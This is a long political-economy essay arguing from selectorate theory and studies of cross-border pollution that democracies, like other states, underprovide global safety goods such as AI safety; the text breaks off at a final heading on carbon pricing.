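# Why democracies may underprovide global safety goods, including AI safety

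## Winning coalitions, public goods and global safety

A global public good, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, benefits people in all countries, whoever pays for it. Global public goods that lower the risk of large-scale harm, such as pandemic control, can be called global safety goods. Many researchers would include the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because a dangerous AI system could hurt people far from the country that built it.

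No world government exists to provide global safety goods or make countries pay for them, so they depend on what national governments choose to do. Political scientists have a well-developed argument for expecting democracies to provide more public goods than autocracies. But that argument concerns goods within a single country, and it is much less clear how far it applies to goods that cross borders.

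### Why leaders supply public goods

The reason comes from selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They wanted to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity can lose office while others who bring corruption, war and misery stay in power. They assume that all leaders want to stay in power, because they need it to do anything else they hope to do.

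Whether leaders keep power depends on two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone in a country who has a formal say in choosing its leader. In a modern democracy that is the electorate; in a one-party state it may be the party's members. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. S and W also denote the sizes of these groups. In an autocracy, W is often a small circle of powerful people, such as generals or senior officials. In a democracy, it is a large share of the population, though the exact size varies with the electoral rules. A party that wins half the districts with half the votes in each can govern with about a quarter of the vote, while a president elected by direct national vote needs closer to half. Because the theory's predictions depend on W, "large-coalition state" is a more exact term for what most people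 would call a democracy.

The leader controls a pool of resources and can spend it on private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as money, contracts or government posts, benefit only the people who receive them. Public goods, such as the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country, and nobody there can be excluded. The leader keeps whatever she does not need to spend on these goods and uses it for her own purposes.

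*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader who has $1,000 and could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in society. If she needs ten supporters, she can pay each of them $100, and they will prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, she can pay each of them only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the private payment is also $20, so the two options are equal. She therefore does better to pay her supporters privately if she needs fewer than fifty, and to provide the public good, which benefits everyone, if she needs more.

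This arithmetic does not depend on the leader's character. According to the lecture notes in *Applications*, from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on international relations, a leader with a large coalition is not more civic-minded than one with a small coalition. The first has more people to satisfy with the same budget. A leader who supplies public goods out of self-interest will do so only as far as it benefits her.

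Real policies usually mix public and private goods. National defence protects everyone in the country and also enriches the firms that make the weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that the amount of private reward depends on whether the government puts the contracts up for public bidding or hands them to cronies. The prediction is therefore that the mix of spending shifts from private towards public goods as W grows.

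When the selectorate (S) is large and the winning coalition (W) is small, a supporter who defects to a challenger will probably be left out of the new coalition, and the fear of losing everything keeps him loyal even if the leader gives him little. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016) report in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* that critics doubt S and W mean much in some authoritarian regimes and dispute the usual measures of both. The theory's core prediction about large coalitions is what matters for global goods.

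### Public inside one country

In selectorate theory, public goods are goods that benefit the residents of a single state. The model does not include foreigners. Its standard examples include property rights and the rule of law, which do little for people abroad, and national defence, which protects citizens but may threaten people in neighbouring countries. A large coalition gives a leader a reason to supply all of these, but the theory does not address whether the rest of the world gains or loses.

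Economists classify goods by whether a provider can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Taking national borders into account as well gives five kinds.

| Kind of good | Can the provider shut people out? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A bribe, a government post |
| Club good | Yes, outsiders to the club | No | A satellite network |
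| Common good | No | Yes | Fish in the open ocean |
| National public good | Not within the country | No | The rule of law |
| Global public good | No | No | A stable climate |

The difference between the last two rows affects efficiency. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) uses a simple model in which each country weighs its own benefits against its own costs. If a good is purely domestic, the amount that is best for the country is also best for the world, because nobody abroad gains or loses. If some of the benefit spills over to other countries, the country contributes too little. Its go-it-alone level is what it contributes when it counts only its own benefits, and the global optimum is the contribution that maximises the summed benefits of all countries, net of cost. For a global public good, the go-it-alone level falls below the global optimum even if every government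 is competent, honest and perfectly responsive to its citizens.

### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) assesses whether this framework helps with advanced AI. It defines AI safety as measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems.

AI safety can be described as a global public good because harm from an advanced system may cross borders. A measure that prevents the harm therefore also protects people in other countries, and their protection takes nothing away from anyone else. A developer who pays for the measure bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit, which usually leads to underinvestment. International statements in 2024 had already moved toward treating AI safety as a global public good, though they disagreed about what the good was. Blomquist and colleagues compare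 one from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which stressed safety protocols and ways to verify them, with the Manhattan Declaration, which stressed shared scientific understanding of AI.

Their most useful distinction is between the good itself and the tools for producing it. The good is a world in which AI systems stay safe and controllable, which either everybody has or nobody does. The tools include test methods, expert staff, computing power and money, many of which a government or company can keep to itself. It is therefore fair to call AI safety a global public good when referring to the outcome, but questionable when referring to the tools.

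Published safety research is only partly a public good. If a laboratory publishes a better method for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, every other laboratory can use it without depriving the first. But safety research often makes systems more capable too. Progress in interpretability may improve oversight and also make more powerful and riskier applications possible. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox", and it gives governments a motive to withhold results from competitors. Research that a government shares only with its allies is a club good.

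**Incident reports** are also only partly public, for a different reason. A report of how an AI system failed lets other developers avoid the same failure. It reveals little about how to build a stronger system, and the paper lists incident response protocols and documentation standards among the safety work that is clearly separable from capabilities. But the benefit depends on who can read the report, and one that goes only to a regulator or a circle of companies is again a club good. Organisations have a bad reason to limit readership, since publication can embarrass them, and a good one, since it can tell attackers about a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

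**Secure containment of agents** comes closer to a pure public good. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running code or using the internet, and containment keeps it inside the environment where its developers meant it to work. When containment holds, it protects people everywhere from whatever the agent would have done outside, and the developer cannot limit that protection to its own country. A company can, however, keep the know-how behind good containment secret, which is harmful because unsafe development anywhere can create risks for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, where an outbreak in one place can spread across borders.

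**Restraint in a race** has the most purely public benefits of the four and is probably the hardest to obtain. A country that delays a dangerous system lowers the risk for everyone, including its rivals, but it also gives those rivals a chance to overtake it. If they use that chance to rush ahead with equally dangerous systems, the delay may add very little safety. A government that fears this outcome has a reason not to be the first to hold back.

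All four examples involve decisions that only a few governments can make. Most of the risk may come from a handful of countries, while the consequences reach the whole world. The paper acknowledges that its framing can make a good that belongs to everyone look like no one's particular responsibility, which is convenient for the states and companies with the most power to act.

### The argument in steps

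The argument that democracies underprovide global safety goods combines selectorate theory with these facts about borders. It can be stated as five premises and a conclusion.

1. A leader who wants to stay in office must satisfy the members of the winning coalition.
2. The members of a national winning coalition come from that country's own selectorate. Foreigners are in no national coalition but their own.
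3. Harm abroad therefore counts for little in the leader's decisions, unless it rebounds on the coalition or the coalition's members care about it.
4. States also seek advantage over their rivals, and some safety measures cost them that advantage.
5. A state enjoys a global safety good whether or not it has paid for it, so each state is tempted to free-ride, that is, to leave the paying to others.

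A large winning coalition gives a leader a weaker reason to provide global safety goods than to provide national public goods. The claim that democracies provide more safety than autocracies is therefore weaker for global goods than for national ones.

The opening steps are hard to dispute for anyone who accepts selectorate theory. Its founders have reasoned the same way about foreign policy. In *Intervention and Democracy*, a study of whether military intervention spreads democracy, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) begin by asking which of the target state's policies matter most to the political survival of the intervening state's leader. They consider the welfare of the target state's people only insofar as it affects that leader's survival.

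The claim about harm abroad is less settled because it has two exceptions. Some global harms, such as a pandemic or a runaway AI system, would hurt the leader's own voters, and to that extent the coalition has a selfish reason to want protection. Voters may also care about foreigners for the foreigners' sake. The size of each exception is an empirical question.

Rivalry and free-riding raise another difficulty because they affect every state, whatever the size of its coalition. Autocrats also want to beat their rivals and let other states pay for safety, and their coalitions contain no foreigners either. So most of the premises explain why states in general do too little, but they give less reason to expect democracies in particular to lose their lead.

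### Two claims to keep apart

"Democracies underprovide global safety" can mean two things. The absolute claim is that democracies provide less than the global optimum. The comparative claim is that they provide no more than autocracies do. Suppose the global optimum is for a country to provide 100 units of a safety good, and that a democracy provides 20 while an otherwise similar autocracy provides 5. The absolute claim is then true, but the comparative claim is false. If both provide 10, both claims are true. Evidence for one claim therefore isn't necessarily evidence for the other. The conclusion above is weaker than the comparative claim, because it allows democracies' advantage over autocracies to shrink without disappearing.

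The absolute claim, that democracies underprovide global safety goods, requires little more than spillovers and governments that count mainly their own citizens' benefits. The comparative claim, that democracies do worse than autocracies, requires some reason why democratic incentives should weaken more than autocratic ones when benefits cross borders. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) granted that democracy might help less with global problems than with local ones, since democratic politics takes place mostly at home. But they saw no reason to assume that the weakening would be systematically stronger for democracies than for nondemocracies.

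That is a serious objection to the comparative claim, though perhaps not a decisive one. According to the same article, members of an autocratic elite can often escape the results of bad policy, for example by moving away from local pollution, while ordinary voters have fewer ways out. A global catastrophe would be harder for the elite to escape. An autocrat's inner circle might then want protection from it nearly as much as voters do, which would narrow the gap between the two kinds of government by giving autocrats more reason to provide that protection.

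Harstad observes that democracies seem more likely than other states to join international agreements. Bättig and Bernauer compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that more democratic countries made stronger political commitments to limit climate change, measured partly by how quickly they ratified the relevant treaties. However, the effect of democracy on their emissions was ambiguous.

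## What selectorate theory predicts when benefits cross borders

Selectorate theory was developed for goods inside one country, but its account of a leader's choice also works for goods that benefit foreigners. We can use it to work out which global goods a leader would fund and how that compares with what the world needs.

### The cost-divided-by-W rule

Suppose a public good costs C. A leader who drops it can split C equally among the W members of her winning coalition as private rewards, so each gets C/W. A supporter therefore prefers the public good only if it is worth more than C/W to him.

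Competition for office makes the leader respect her supporters' preferences. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2002 model, a challenger appears in every round and proposes his own budget. If the leader pays for something that each supporter values at less than C/W, its cost divided by the size of her winning coalition, the challenger can leave it out and promise them the money instead.

A leader has some room to disappoint her supporters, because a defector's chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition is only W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. That chance is one half in a democracy with 160 million voters and a winning coalition of 80 million, but one in a thousand in a one-party state with a million party members and a winning coalition of a thousand. The autocrat can therefore keep his supporters while spending much less on them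 than a challenger would offer. If he cared about global safety, he could spend the difference on it, while a democratic leader with the same convictions would have less to spare. But the theory gives no reason to expect either leader to have such convictions.

Most leaders decide how much of a good to provide, and not only whether to provide it. For that case the 2002 model has a second formula:

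V_x / p = V_g / W

The left side is the extra satisfaction a supporter gets when the leader spends one more dollar on the public good, which costs p per unit. The right side is the extra satisfaction he gets when she instead splits that dollar among the W members of her coalition as private rewards. If the left side is larger, the leader can please her coalition more without spending more by moving money from private rewards to the public good, and she does so until the two sides are equal. A larger W shrinks the right side, so the public good's share of spending grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive this result for systems in which the winning coalition is no more than about half of the selectorate.

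Neither formula contains the number of people who benefit outside the coalition, so their benefit has no influence on the leader's choice.

### A safety programme that costs $10 billion

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that makes advanced AI systems less dangerous everywhere. The programme would be worth the same amount to every person on Earth, and no other country would help pay for it. The table shows how much the programme must be worth to each person to beat handing out the money.

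| Whose benefits count | Number of people | Worth needed per person |
|---|---|---|
| An autocrat's winning coalition | 1,000 | $10 million |
| A democratic leader's winning coalition | 80 million | about $125 |
| Every American | about 345 million | about $29 |
| Everyone on Earth | about 8.3 billion | about $1.20 |

The figure of 80 million is roughly the number of votes that wins an American presidential election.

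If the programme is worth $10 to each person, it costs $10 billion and gives the world $83 billion in benefits. Both leaders still refuse it, because the autocrat's supporters would rather have $10 million each and the democratic leader's supporters would rather have $125 each. Even a government that gave equal weight to every American would refuse, because Americans would receive only about $3.5 billion of the benefit.

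If the programme is worth $50 to each person, Americans together gain about $17 billion. A government that counted the benefit to every American would now pay for it on national grounds alone. A leader who counts only the benefit to her coalition still refuses, because she ignores the gains to other Americans just as she ignores the gains to foreigners.

If the programme is worth $200 to each person, the democratic leader funds it, since $200 is more than $125. The autocrat still refuses. For him to fund it, members of his inner circle would have to value it 50,000 times as highly as ordinary citizens do, which is hard to imagine unless it removed a serious threat to their lives.

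In this example, the democracy still does much better than the autocracy when benefits cross borders. It pays for programmes worth between $125 and $10 million per person, and the autocracy does not. But neither government pays for programmes worth between $1.20 and $125 per person, even though the world would gain from them. The democratic leader acts only when a programme's worldwide benefits are at least about a hundred times its cost. The absolute claim that democracies underprovide is therefore true here, but the comparative claim that they do no better than autocracies is false.

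Of the assumptions behind these numbers, the size of the coalition matters most. Under electoral rules that let a party govern with a quarter of the vote, the coalition might be 40 million. The threshold then doubles to $250, and the democracy turns down the $200 programme as well. Small democracies do worse still, because the threshold depends on the number of supporters, not their share of the population. A leader who needs 1.5 million voters would fund a $10 billion programme alone only if it was worth about $6,700 to each of them.

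The example probably sets the autocrat's threshold too high, however, because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that each extra unit of private reward adds less satisfaction than the one before. A general who already owns several houses may care little about another million dollars. This diminishing satisfaction lowers the right side of the second formula and gives even a small-coalition leader some reason to buy public goods. The gap between the two regimes is therefore smaller than 80,000 to 1, though closing it would take a great deal of satiation.

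### How much safety each leader buys

A yes-or-no example leaves out the choice of how much to spend on safety. Suppose each doubling of safety spending is worth the same amount to a person, about $87. The value to that person of the last dollar spent is then $125 divided by total spending. If a dollar of private reward is always worth a dollar, the leader's best level of safety spending is $125 multiplied by W, the size of the winning coalition.

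The autocrat with a thousand supporters would spend $125,000, and the democratic leader would spend $10 billion. A government that counted the benefits to every American would spend about $43 billion, the go-it-alone level. The global optimum would be about $1 trillion.

The democracy's shortfall therefore has a domestic part and an international part. The democracy spends less than a quarter of the go-it-alone level because its leader needs the support of only some of the voters. The go-it-alone level is itself about one twenty-fourth of the global optimum because most of the people who benefit live elsewhere. The autocracy faces the same international factor of 24, but it does much worse because its domestic factor is much larger.

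The trillion-dollar figure depends on the curve I assumed for the benefits, so it isn't an estimate of what the world should spend on AI safety. The gaps would be smaller if extra spending lost its value faster. For example, if the value of the last dollar were inversely proportional to the square of total spending, the democracy would provide about a tenth of the global optimum instead of a hundredth, and about 280 times as much as the autocracy instead of 80,000 times.

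### Whether foreign beneficiaries change the theory

*The Political Survival of Global Environmental Public Goods* (de Jager 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, argues that global goods don't require a separate theory. On this view, leaders care first about staying in office, so it should matter little to them that other leaders' constituents benefit too. A leader with a large coalition still needs public goods to satisfy it, and some of the goods her supporters want, such as a stable climate, are global.

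De Jager considers two complications. First, a single state can hardly ever produce a global good alone. He accepts that the need for cooperation makes production much harder, but argues that large-coalition leaders should still value the result more than other leaders do, and so be more willing to contribute. Second, a leader could provide only domestic public goods. He answers that voters may specifically want a global good, and that domestic spending has diminishing returns. Once a country has good roads, another billion dollars for roads adds little, and a global good may be a better use of the money. He therefore expects leaders to focus on the global goods that their coalition values highly or that yield high returns.

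This correctly explains why leaders are willing to pay anything at all. It also explains why the $200 programme passes, since the supporters get their $200 whether or not anyone abroad benefits.

Leaders may still provide too little, because a leader who doesn't mind foreigners benefiting also has no reason to pay for their benefit. Suppose a programme produces benefits worth $100 billion in total. If they all go to Americans, each receives about $290, and the democratic leader funds the programme. If they are spread evenly over the world, each American receives about $12, and she refuses, even though the cost and the total benefit are the same. De Jager argues that the theory still applies because leaders have little interest in other leaders' constituents, but that lack of interest also causes the shortfall.

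Domestic public goods make this worse. The leader's budget is limited, so the programme has to beat schools, hospitals and defence as well as C/W. She compares them all by the benefit that a supporter gets per dollar, which puts a programme whose benefits mostly go abroad at a disadvantage. A global good worth $200 to each supporter loses to a hospital programme that costs the same and is worth $300. Diminishing returns at home help global goods, as de Jager says, but only after the leader has bought the better domestic ones.

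De Jager also tested his view using contributions to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which relies on voluntary payments for about 95% of its budget. Using 2018 data, he checked whether states with larger winning coalitions were more likely to sit on a committee that advises UNEP's governing body, were more likely to pay into UNEP's core fund, and paid more per head. He ran each test with and without controls for income, economic growth, foreign investment, regime durability and vulnerability to climate risks.

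Coalition size had no significant effect on committee membership. It predicted whether a state paid anything, but only without controls. The strongest result was that, among the 72 states that paid, those with larger coalitions paid significantly more per person, with or without controls.

This is modest evidence that democracies contribute more. It covers one organisation in one year, and the clearest result leaves out the states that paid nothing. De Jager reports similar results from versions of the analysis that included those states, but they fitted the data badly. Paying into a UN fund is also much easier than cutting emissions, and states that pay more than others may still not pay enough.

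### If large coalitions buy club goods

The $10 billion example assumes that a leader who cannot afford to pay off her supporters one by one will turn to public goods. Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that this step depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. In their simpler models, which keep those assumptions but avoid those choices, leaders of more inclusive regimes do not clearly rely on public goods to stay in office, though they may be more likely to provide club goods. The theory's prediction that democracies will keep peace with one another also becomes ambiguous.

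A club good might appeal to a leader because it buys more loyalty for the same money. Suppose she could spend the $10 billion on something that her 80 million supporters share and nobody else can use, and that is worth $200 to each of them, the same as the safety programme. A supporter who defects might lose the club good, but he would keep the benefits of a safer world whoever was in power.

A government that thinks about AI in this way might pay to protect the computer systems of its own agencies and companies against AI agents, and keep the tools to itself. Its voters would be safer, but the agents would be just as dangerous to everyone else.

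Ballots are secret, so a leader can't direct benefits to exactly the people who voted for her. She has to aim at regions, industries or age groups, and much of the benefit will go to people who voted for her opponent. For a coalition of 80 million, the difference between a club good and a national public good may therefore be fairly small. The spillover to opponents matters less for a safety good, because a benefit that reaches every American can still exclude everyone abroad.

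Arena and Nicoletti want to revise the theory while still giving the size of the winning coalition a central place. They therefore keep the premises that a leader must satisfy her coalition and that no foreigners belong to it, but they doubt that a large coalition leads to public goods. If they are right, the democratic leader might refuse even the $200 programme. The democratic advantage on global safety would then be smaller than the arithmetic suggests, and the case that democracies provide too little would be stronger.

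### The dispute over the evidence

Other critics accept the logic for the sake of argument but question whether the data support it. The founders' book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, tested selectorate theory by comparing many countries on outcomes such as health, education, civil liberties and corruption. It reported that coalition size (W) explained these outcomes even after controlling for how democratic a country was. This mattered because the book's measure of W is highly correlated with democracy (about 0.8), so W might otherwise be just another name for democracy.

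Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in how selectorate theory's founders had controlled for democracy. The founders had removed the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could predict, and included only the remainder in the regression. This technique, called residualization, attributes to W everything that W and democracy explain jointly. Clarke and Stone proved that it gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out.

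In their example of national savings rates, the original estimate of W's effect was 12.64, which suggested that larger coalitions went with much more saving. But the founders had treated income in the same way as democracy. Because large-coalition countries tend to be richer and richer countries save more, the treatment of income added 23.04 to the estimate. Democracy went with less saving, so its treatment subtracted 7.82. Without these two distortions, the estimate is −2.58, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

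Clarke and Stone repeated this correction for 70 estimates from the book's two central empirical chapters. In 33 cases the effect lost statistical significance or remained significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 cases. For instance, the founders had claimed that people in countries with the largest coalitions live almost 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too high.

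Two of the outcomes, openness to trade and war, reach beyond a country's borders. After the correction, the effect of coalition size on openness to trade held up and was, if anything, stronger, but its effect on war changed sign. The theory's founders class both open trade and peace as public goods. Peace is much closer to a global safety good, so these results are not encouraging for extending the theory to global safety.

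Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the theory's founders, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization but denied that it refuted the theory. Their new tests dropped the technique and controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size (W). Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

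The two sides agree on the statistical error but disagree about what to attribute to W and what to democracy. Bormann and colleagues describe how the founders scored W: a country gets one point each for a non-military regime, a chief executive who did not inherit office or win it in a rigged or unopposed election, open recruitment to that office, and competitive parties. Most people would call a country with all four features democratic, so the answer depends partly on whether those features are counted as W or as democracy.

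The score is also too coarse for the cost-divided-by-W rule. It has only five possible values and does not measure how many people a leader needs. A country can get the top score whether its leader needs a quarter of the votes or half of them, although that difference changed the outcome for the $200 programme. Bormann and colleagues found that the measured winning coalition was larger than the selectorate, which is supposed to contain it, in 1,513 of 12,459 observations. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) has since introduced a measure built from the indicators of V-Dem, a project that rates political institutions around the world. De Jager used this measure for his UNEP tests. It may well be better, but it is still an index of institutions and does not count supporters.

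The dispute affects the explanation for democracies' advantage in providing public goods more than the advantage itself. Clarke and Stone concluded that the effects the founders had credited to coalition size belong to democracy, not that democracies provide no more public goods than autocracies. If so, the advantage may come from something else, such as a free press or habits of fair treatment, and the cost-divided-by-W rule can't predict how it changes when benefits cross borders. A free press could report harm abroad as well as harm at home, in which case the advantage would extend abroad more than the rule implies, or it could report only what interests domestic readers.

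A further criticism, made by Cao and Ward (2015) in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, is that a large winning coalition is not enough to produce public goods. Many public goods also need a state that can plan, legislate and enforce, and a leader who expects the regime to fall soon has little reason to invest in a good that takes years to arrive. Cao and Ward tested this on air pollution and found little support for selectorate theory in its original form. In their results, the democracies that controlled pollution better than autocracies were those that combined a large winning coalition with a stable regime and a capable government.

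This matters for the $10 billion programme because the example assumes that the money buys safety as soon as the leader spends it. A government that lacked people to test AI systems, or the power to make companies fix them, would get less safety for the same money. Each supporter's benefit would fall, possibly below $125, and a democratic leader would then have no reason to fund the programme.

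## How democratic governments treat harm that falls abroad

The argument that democracies underprovide global safety assumes that their leaders give little weight to harm outside their own electorate. This can be tested in cases where a government could let the same harm fall on either its own citizens or outsiders. The assumption is wrong if democratic governments treat the two alike. Evidence that they favour their own citizens would support it, but would not show that democracies do worse than autocracies, which may do the same.

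### Pollution sent downstream

When a river carries sewage across a border, the upstream country pays for any treatment plant, but the downstream country gets much of the benefit. Suppose a plant would cost $10 million and prevent $15 million of damage. If the river stays inside the country, the plant is worth building. If 60% of the damage falls across the border, a government that considers only its own citizens counts $6 million of benefit and doesn't build it. If governments decide this way, rivers should be dirtier on stretches that lead to a foreign country than on similar stretches that don't.

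Sigman (2001), in *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers*, used readings from the United Nations' network of river monitoring stations to test whether free-riding increases pollution in international rivers. She concluded that it may do so substantially. Her evidence concerned biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the oxygen that microbes use as they break down sewage and other organic waste, so a high reading means dirty water. According to Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, she found higher BOD at stations just upstream of international borders than at similar stations elsewhere.

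However, her estimates are sensitive to country effects, a statistical adjustment that restricts the comparison to rivers within the same country. Without this adjustment, pollution in a border river may look like free-riding when the country simply keeps all its rivers dirty. But the adjustment could also hide free-riding if a government sets one lax standard for the whole country because so many of its rivers flow abroad.

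In a follow-up paper, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, Sigman (2002) also noted that upstream countries have an incentive to report their cleaner readings selectively. If they do, the real gap is larger than the measured one. The sample is also small and weighted towards Europe. Only 96 of the 291 stations that reported BOD were upstream or downstream of a border or on a river that formed one.

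### Dams above a foreign country

Data on dams avoid the reporting problem, because researchers can map large dams without relying on where governments choose to put monitors. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, divided 381 major river basins into 2,725 areas, each within one country, and counted the dams in each, 4,594 in total. They asked whether an area had more dams if the river flowed on into another country.

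The increase was about 27%, after allowing for differences between countries and river basins, and for an area's size, slope, wetness, population and position along the river. Total reservoir capacity rose by much more, about 96%, but by only 36% where the border was immediately downstream. Near a border, some of a dam's benefits may also go to the neighbour, which makes building there less attractive.

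Olmstead and Sigman claim only that projects are more likely to go ahead when someone else bears part of the harm. They don't claim that countries look for places from which to export harm, and their explanation doesn't require any wish to hurt the neighbour.

The other results are consistent with countries failing to bargain. In principle, downstream countries could pay the upstream country not to build, and this should be easier when there are fewer of them, but the number of downstream countries made no significant difference.

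The 27% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2% to nearly 60%. The result is only weakly significant when the sample is limited to the largest dams. Excluding river areas that straddle a border makes the effect smaller and statistically insignificant, though it also removes about 30% of the areas. Before adjustments, areas upstream of a foreign country average fewer dams than other areas (1.2 versus 2.0), so the effect depends on the adjustments being right.

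The study also pools all types of government. It supports the claim that states discount harm abroad, but it cannot show whether democracies or autocracies discount it more, because the country effects absorb any lasting difference between them.

### Whether democracies pollute their neighbours less

In *Is there an environmental version of the Kantian peace?*, Bernauer and Kuhn (2010) asked whether democracies that trade with one another and share international institutions do each other less environmental harm. The title refers to the idea, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, that such countries rarely go to war with one another. Using data on European rivers from 1970 to 2003, they examined five things that might restrain an upstream country: democracy, supranational institutions, trade, strict environmental policy at home and commitment to international environmental agreements.

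Some of the five factors helped, but their effects differed considerably between pollutants and between definitions of what counts as harming a neighbour. For example, a country can send its neighbour water that is fairly clean by European standards but dirtier than the water it keeps for itself, which counts as harm under one definition but not the other. Bernauer and Kuhn found some support for the Kantian idea, but concluded that free-riding incentives still shaped what states did, and that democracy, trade and regulation "do not easily produce decent international behaviour".

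A later study's results are more favorable to democracy. *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz 2019) mainly examines treaties, but it also records how democratic each country was on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy. It uses readings of BOD, a measure of organic water pollution, from stations within 5 km of a European border. Between 1990 and 2007, each extra point for the upstream country was associated with about 3% less BOD at the border, so a ten-point rise would correspond to roughly a quarter less.

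That effect is large but uncertain. The method compares each river with itself over time, so the result depends on countries whose Polity score changed. In Europe after 1990, most of those were formerly communist states whose heavy industry was also shrinking. Köppel and Sprinz controlled for income and population density but not for the decline of particular industries. The effect was not significant for the Danube rivers alone. More democratic downstream countries received, if anything, dirtier water, which does not fit well with the idea that democracies treat each other especially well.

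The biggest problem is that readings from border stations alone cannot show whether a government gives any weight to people across the border. A democracy might clean its rivers because its own voters swim in them and drink from them, and the neighbour would get cleaner water as a by-product. That would be a real benefit and would support the comparative claim, but it would not show concern for the neighbour. Detecting discounting requires comparing the pollution a country sends abroad with the pollution it keeps, as Sigman did.

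Uneven reporting may also distort the comparison between regimes. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn found in *Biases in International Environmental Datasets* that richer and more democratic countries report more river data to the European Environment Agency, the source of Köppel and Sprinz's readings. Countries also reported less monitoring in river basins under heavier environmental pressure. If the worst readings from the least democratic countries are missing, the data understate democracy's advantage.

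### Borders inside one country

Citizens of neighbouring American states share a constitution, a national government and usually a language. If elected officials gave much weight to anyone outside their electorate, that would probably include people in the next state.

American states have long accused each other of exporting pollution. In 1907 Georgia persuaded the Supreme Court that copper smelters in Tennessee threatened its forests, orchards and people. Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem*, tested whether this is a general pattern. They mapped 16,211 major air polluters and 20,536 sites that generate hazardous solid waste across the continental United States.

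The design depends on comparing air polluters with waste generators. Both kinds of facility benefit from being near people, roads and water, and both can endanger health, but wind carries away only the air pollution. If air polluters are closer to the downwind border than waste generators are, ordinary business reasons are less likely to explain the difference.

Air polluters tend to be closer to a state's downwind border than waste generators are. The odds that a facility is an air polluter rather than a waste generator are 22.4% lower at the point farthest from that border than at the border itself, and 2.5% lower a tenth of the way there. The effect is stronger for facilities that emit highly toxic substances. The location of facilities may explain why earlier research found higher pollution near state borders but little evidence that states enforce the rules less strictly there.

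Monogan and colleagues could not tell whether state governments steered polluters towards the border or companies chose those sites themselves. This is a serious gap if the question is how officials behave, but it weakens the premise less. In either case, people suffer more pollution because they are outside the electorate. Even a company that chooses a border site itself gains partly because the people who breathe its smoke live in another state and cannot vote for the legislature that could stop it.

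The tendency also seems to vary with state policy. According to *Gone with the Wind* (2016), the American Journal of Political Science's summary of the research, it is weaker in states with stronger environmental programmes and greater in states that use generous incentives to attract industry.

Much pollution would cross state lines even if nobody chose sites strategically. *Downwind and Out*, a study of American coal plants, found that 50% to 75% of emissions leave the state of origin within 12 hours, and that the share is closer to 90% for many plants. For water pollution, Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that free-riding degrades water quality by 4% downstream of states authorised to run their own pollution programmes, at a cost of $17 million a year.

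### The same pattern in China

Chinese provinces behave in much the same way, so this evidence doesn't show that elections cause the problem. Kahn and colleagues used readings from 499 river stations run by China's central government, 127 of them at provincial boundaries. In 2005 the boundary stations averaged 10.49 milligrams per litre of chemical oxygen demand (COD), another measure of organic pollution, while stations inside a single province averaged 7.04. These averages don't adjust for other ways boundary stretches may differ, but upstream provinces often put polluting factories near the border.

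A Chinese provincial leader does not answer to voters, either in his own province or downstream. His career depends on superiors in the central government, who are the coalition he must satisfy in the terms of selectorate theory. For years they promoted officials mainly for economic growth and did not ask him about the water downstream.

From 2005, China's central government set binding targets for sulphur dioxide and chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of water pollution, and tied them to local officials' promotion. In 2007 it announced that performance on these targets would outweigh the officials' other achievements. It also let downstream provinces report upstream ones for poor water quality. COD then fell, and it fell faster at provincial boundaries than inside provinces.

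Pollutants outside the targets did not improve in the same way. Petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol are more harmful to health than COD, but they declined no faster at the boundaries than elsewhere. Local leaders were responding to a new rule that tied their careers to the targets, not to a new concern for people downstream.

The Chinese case counts against the idea that democracies are unusually selfish about outsiders. It also suggests that the behaviour stops when an authority above both sides can penalise upstream officials for harm downstream. China had such an authority and was willing to use it. The United States has one too, and in 2014 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that limits pollution blowing across state lines. Countries usually have no such authority above them, so an upstream government, democratic or not, can ignore its neighbour at less risk.

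### The price of a tonne of carbon

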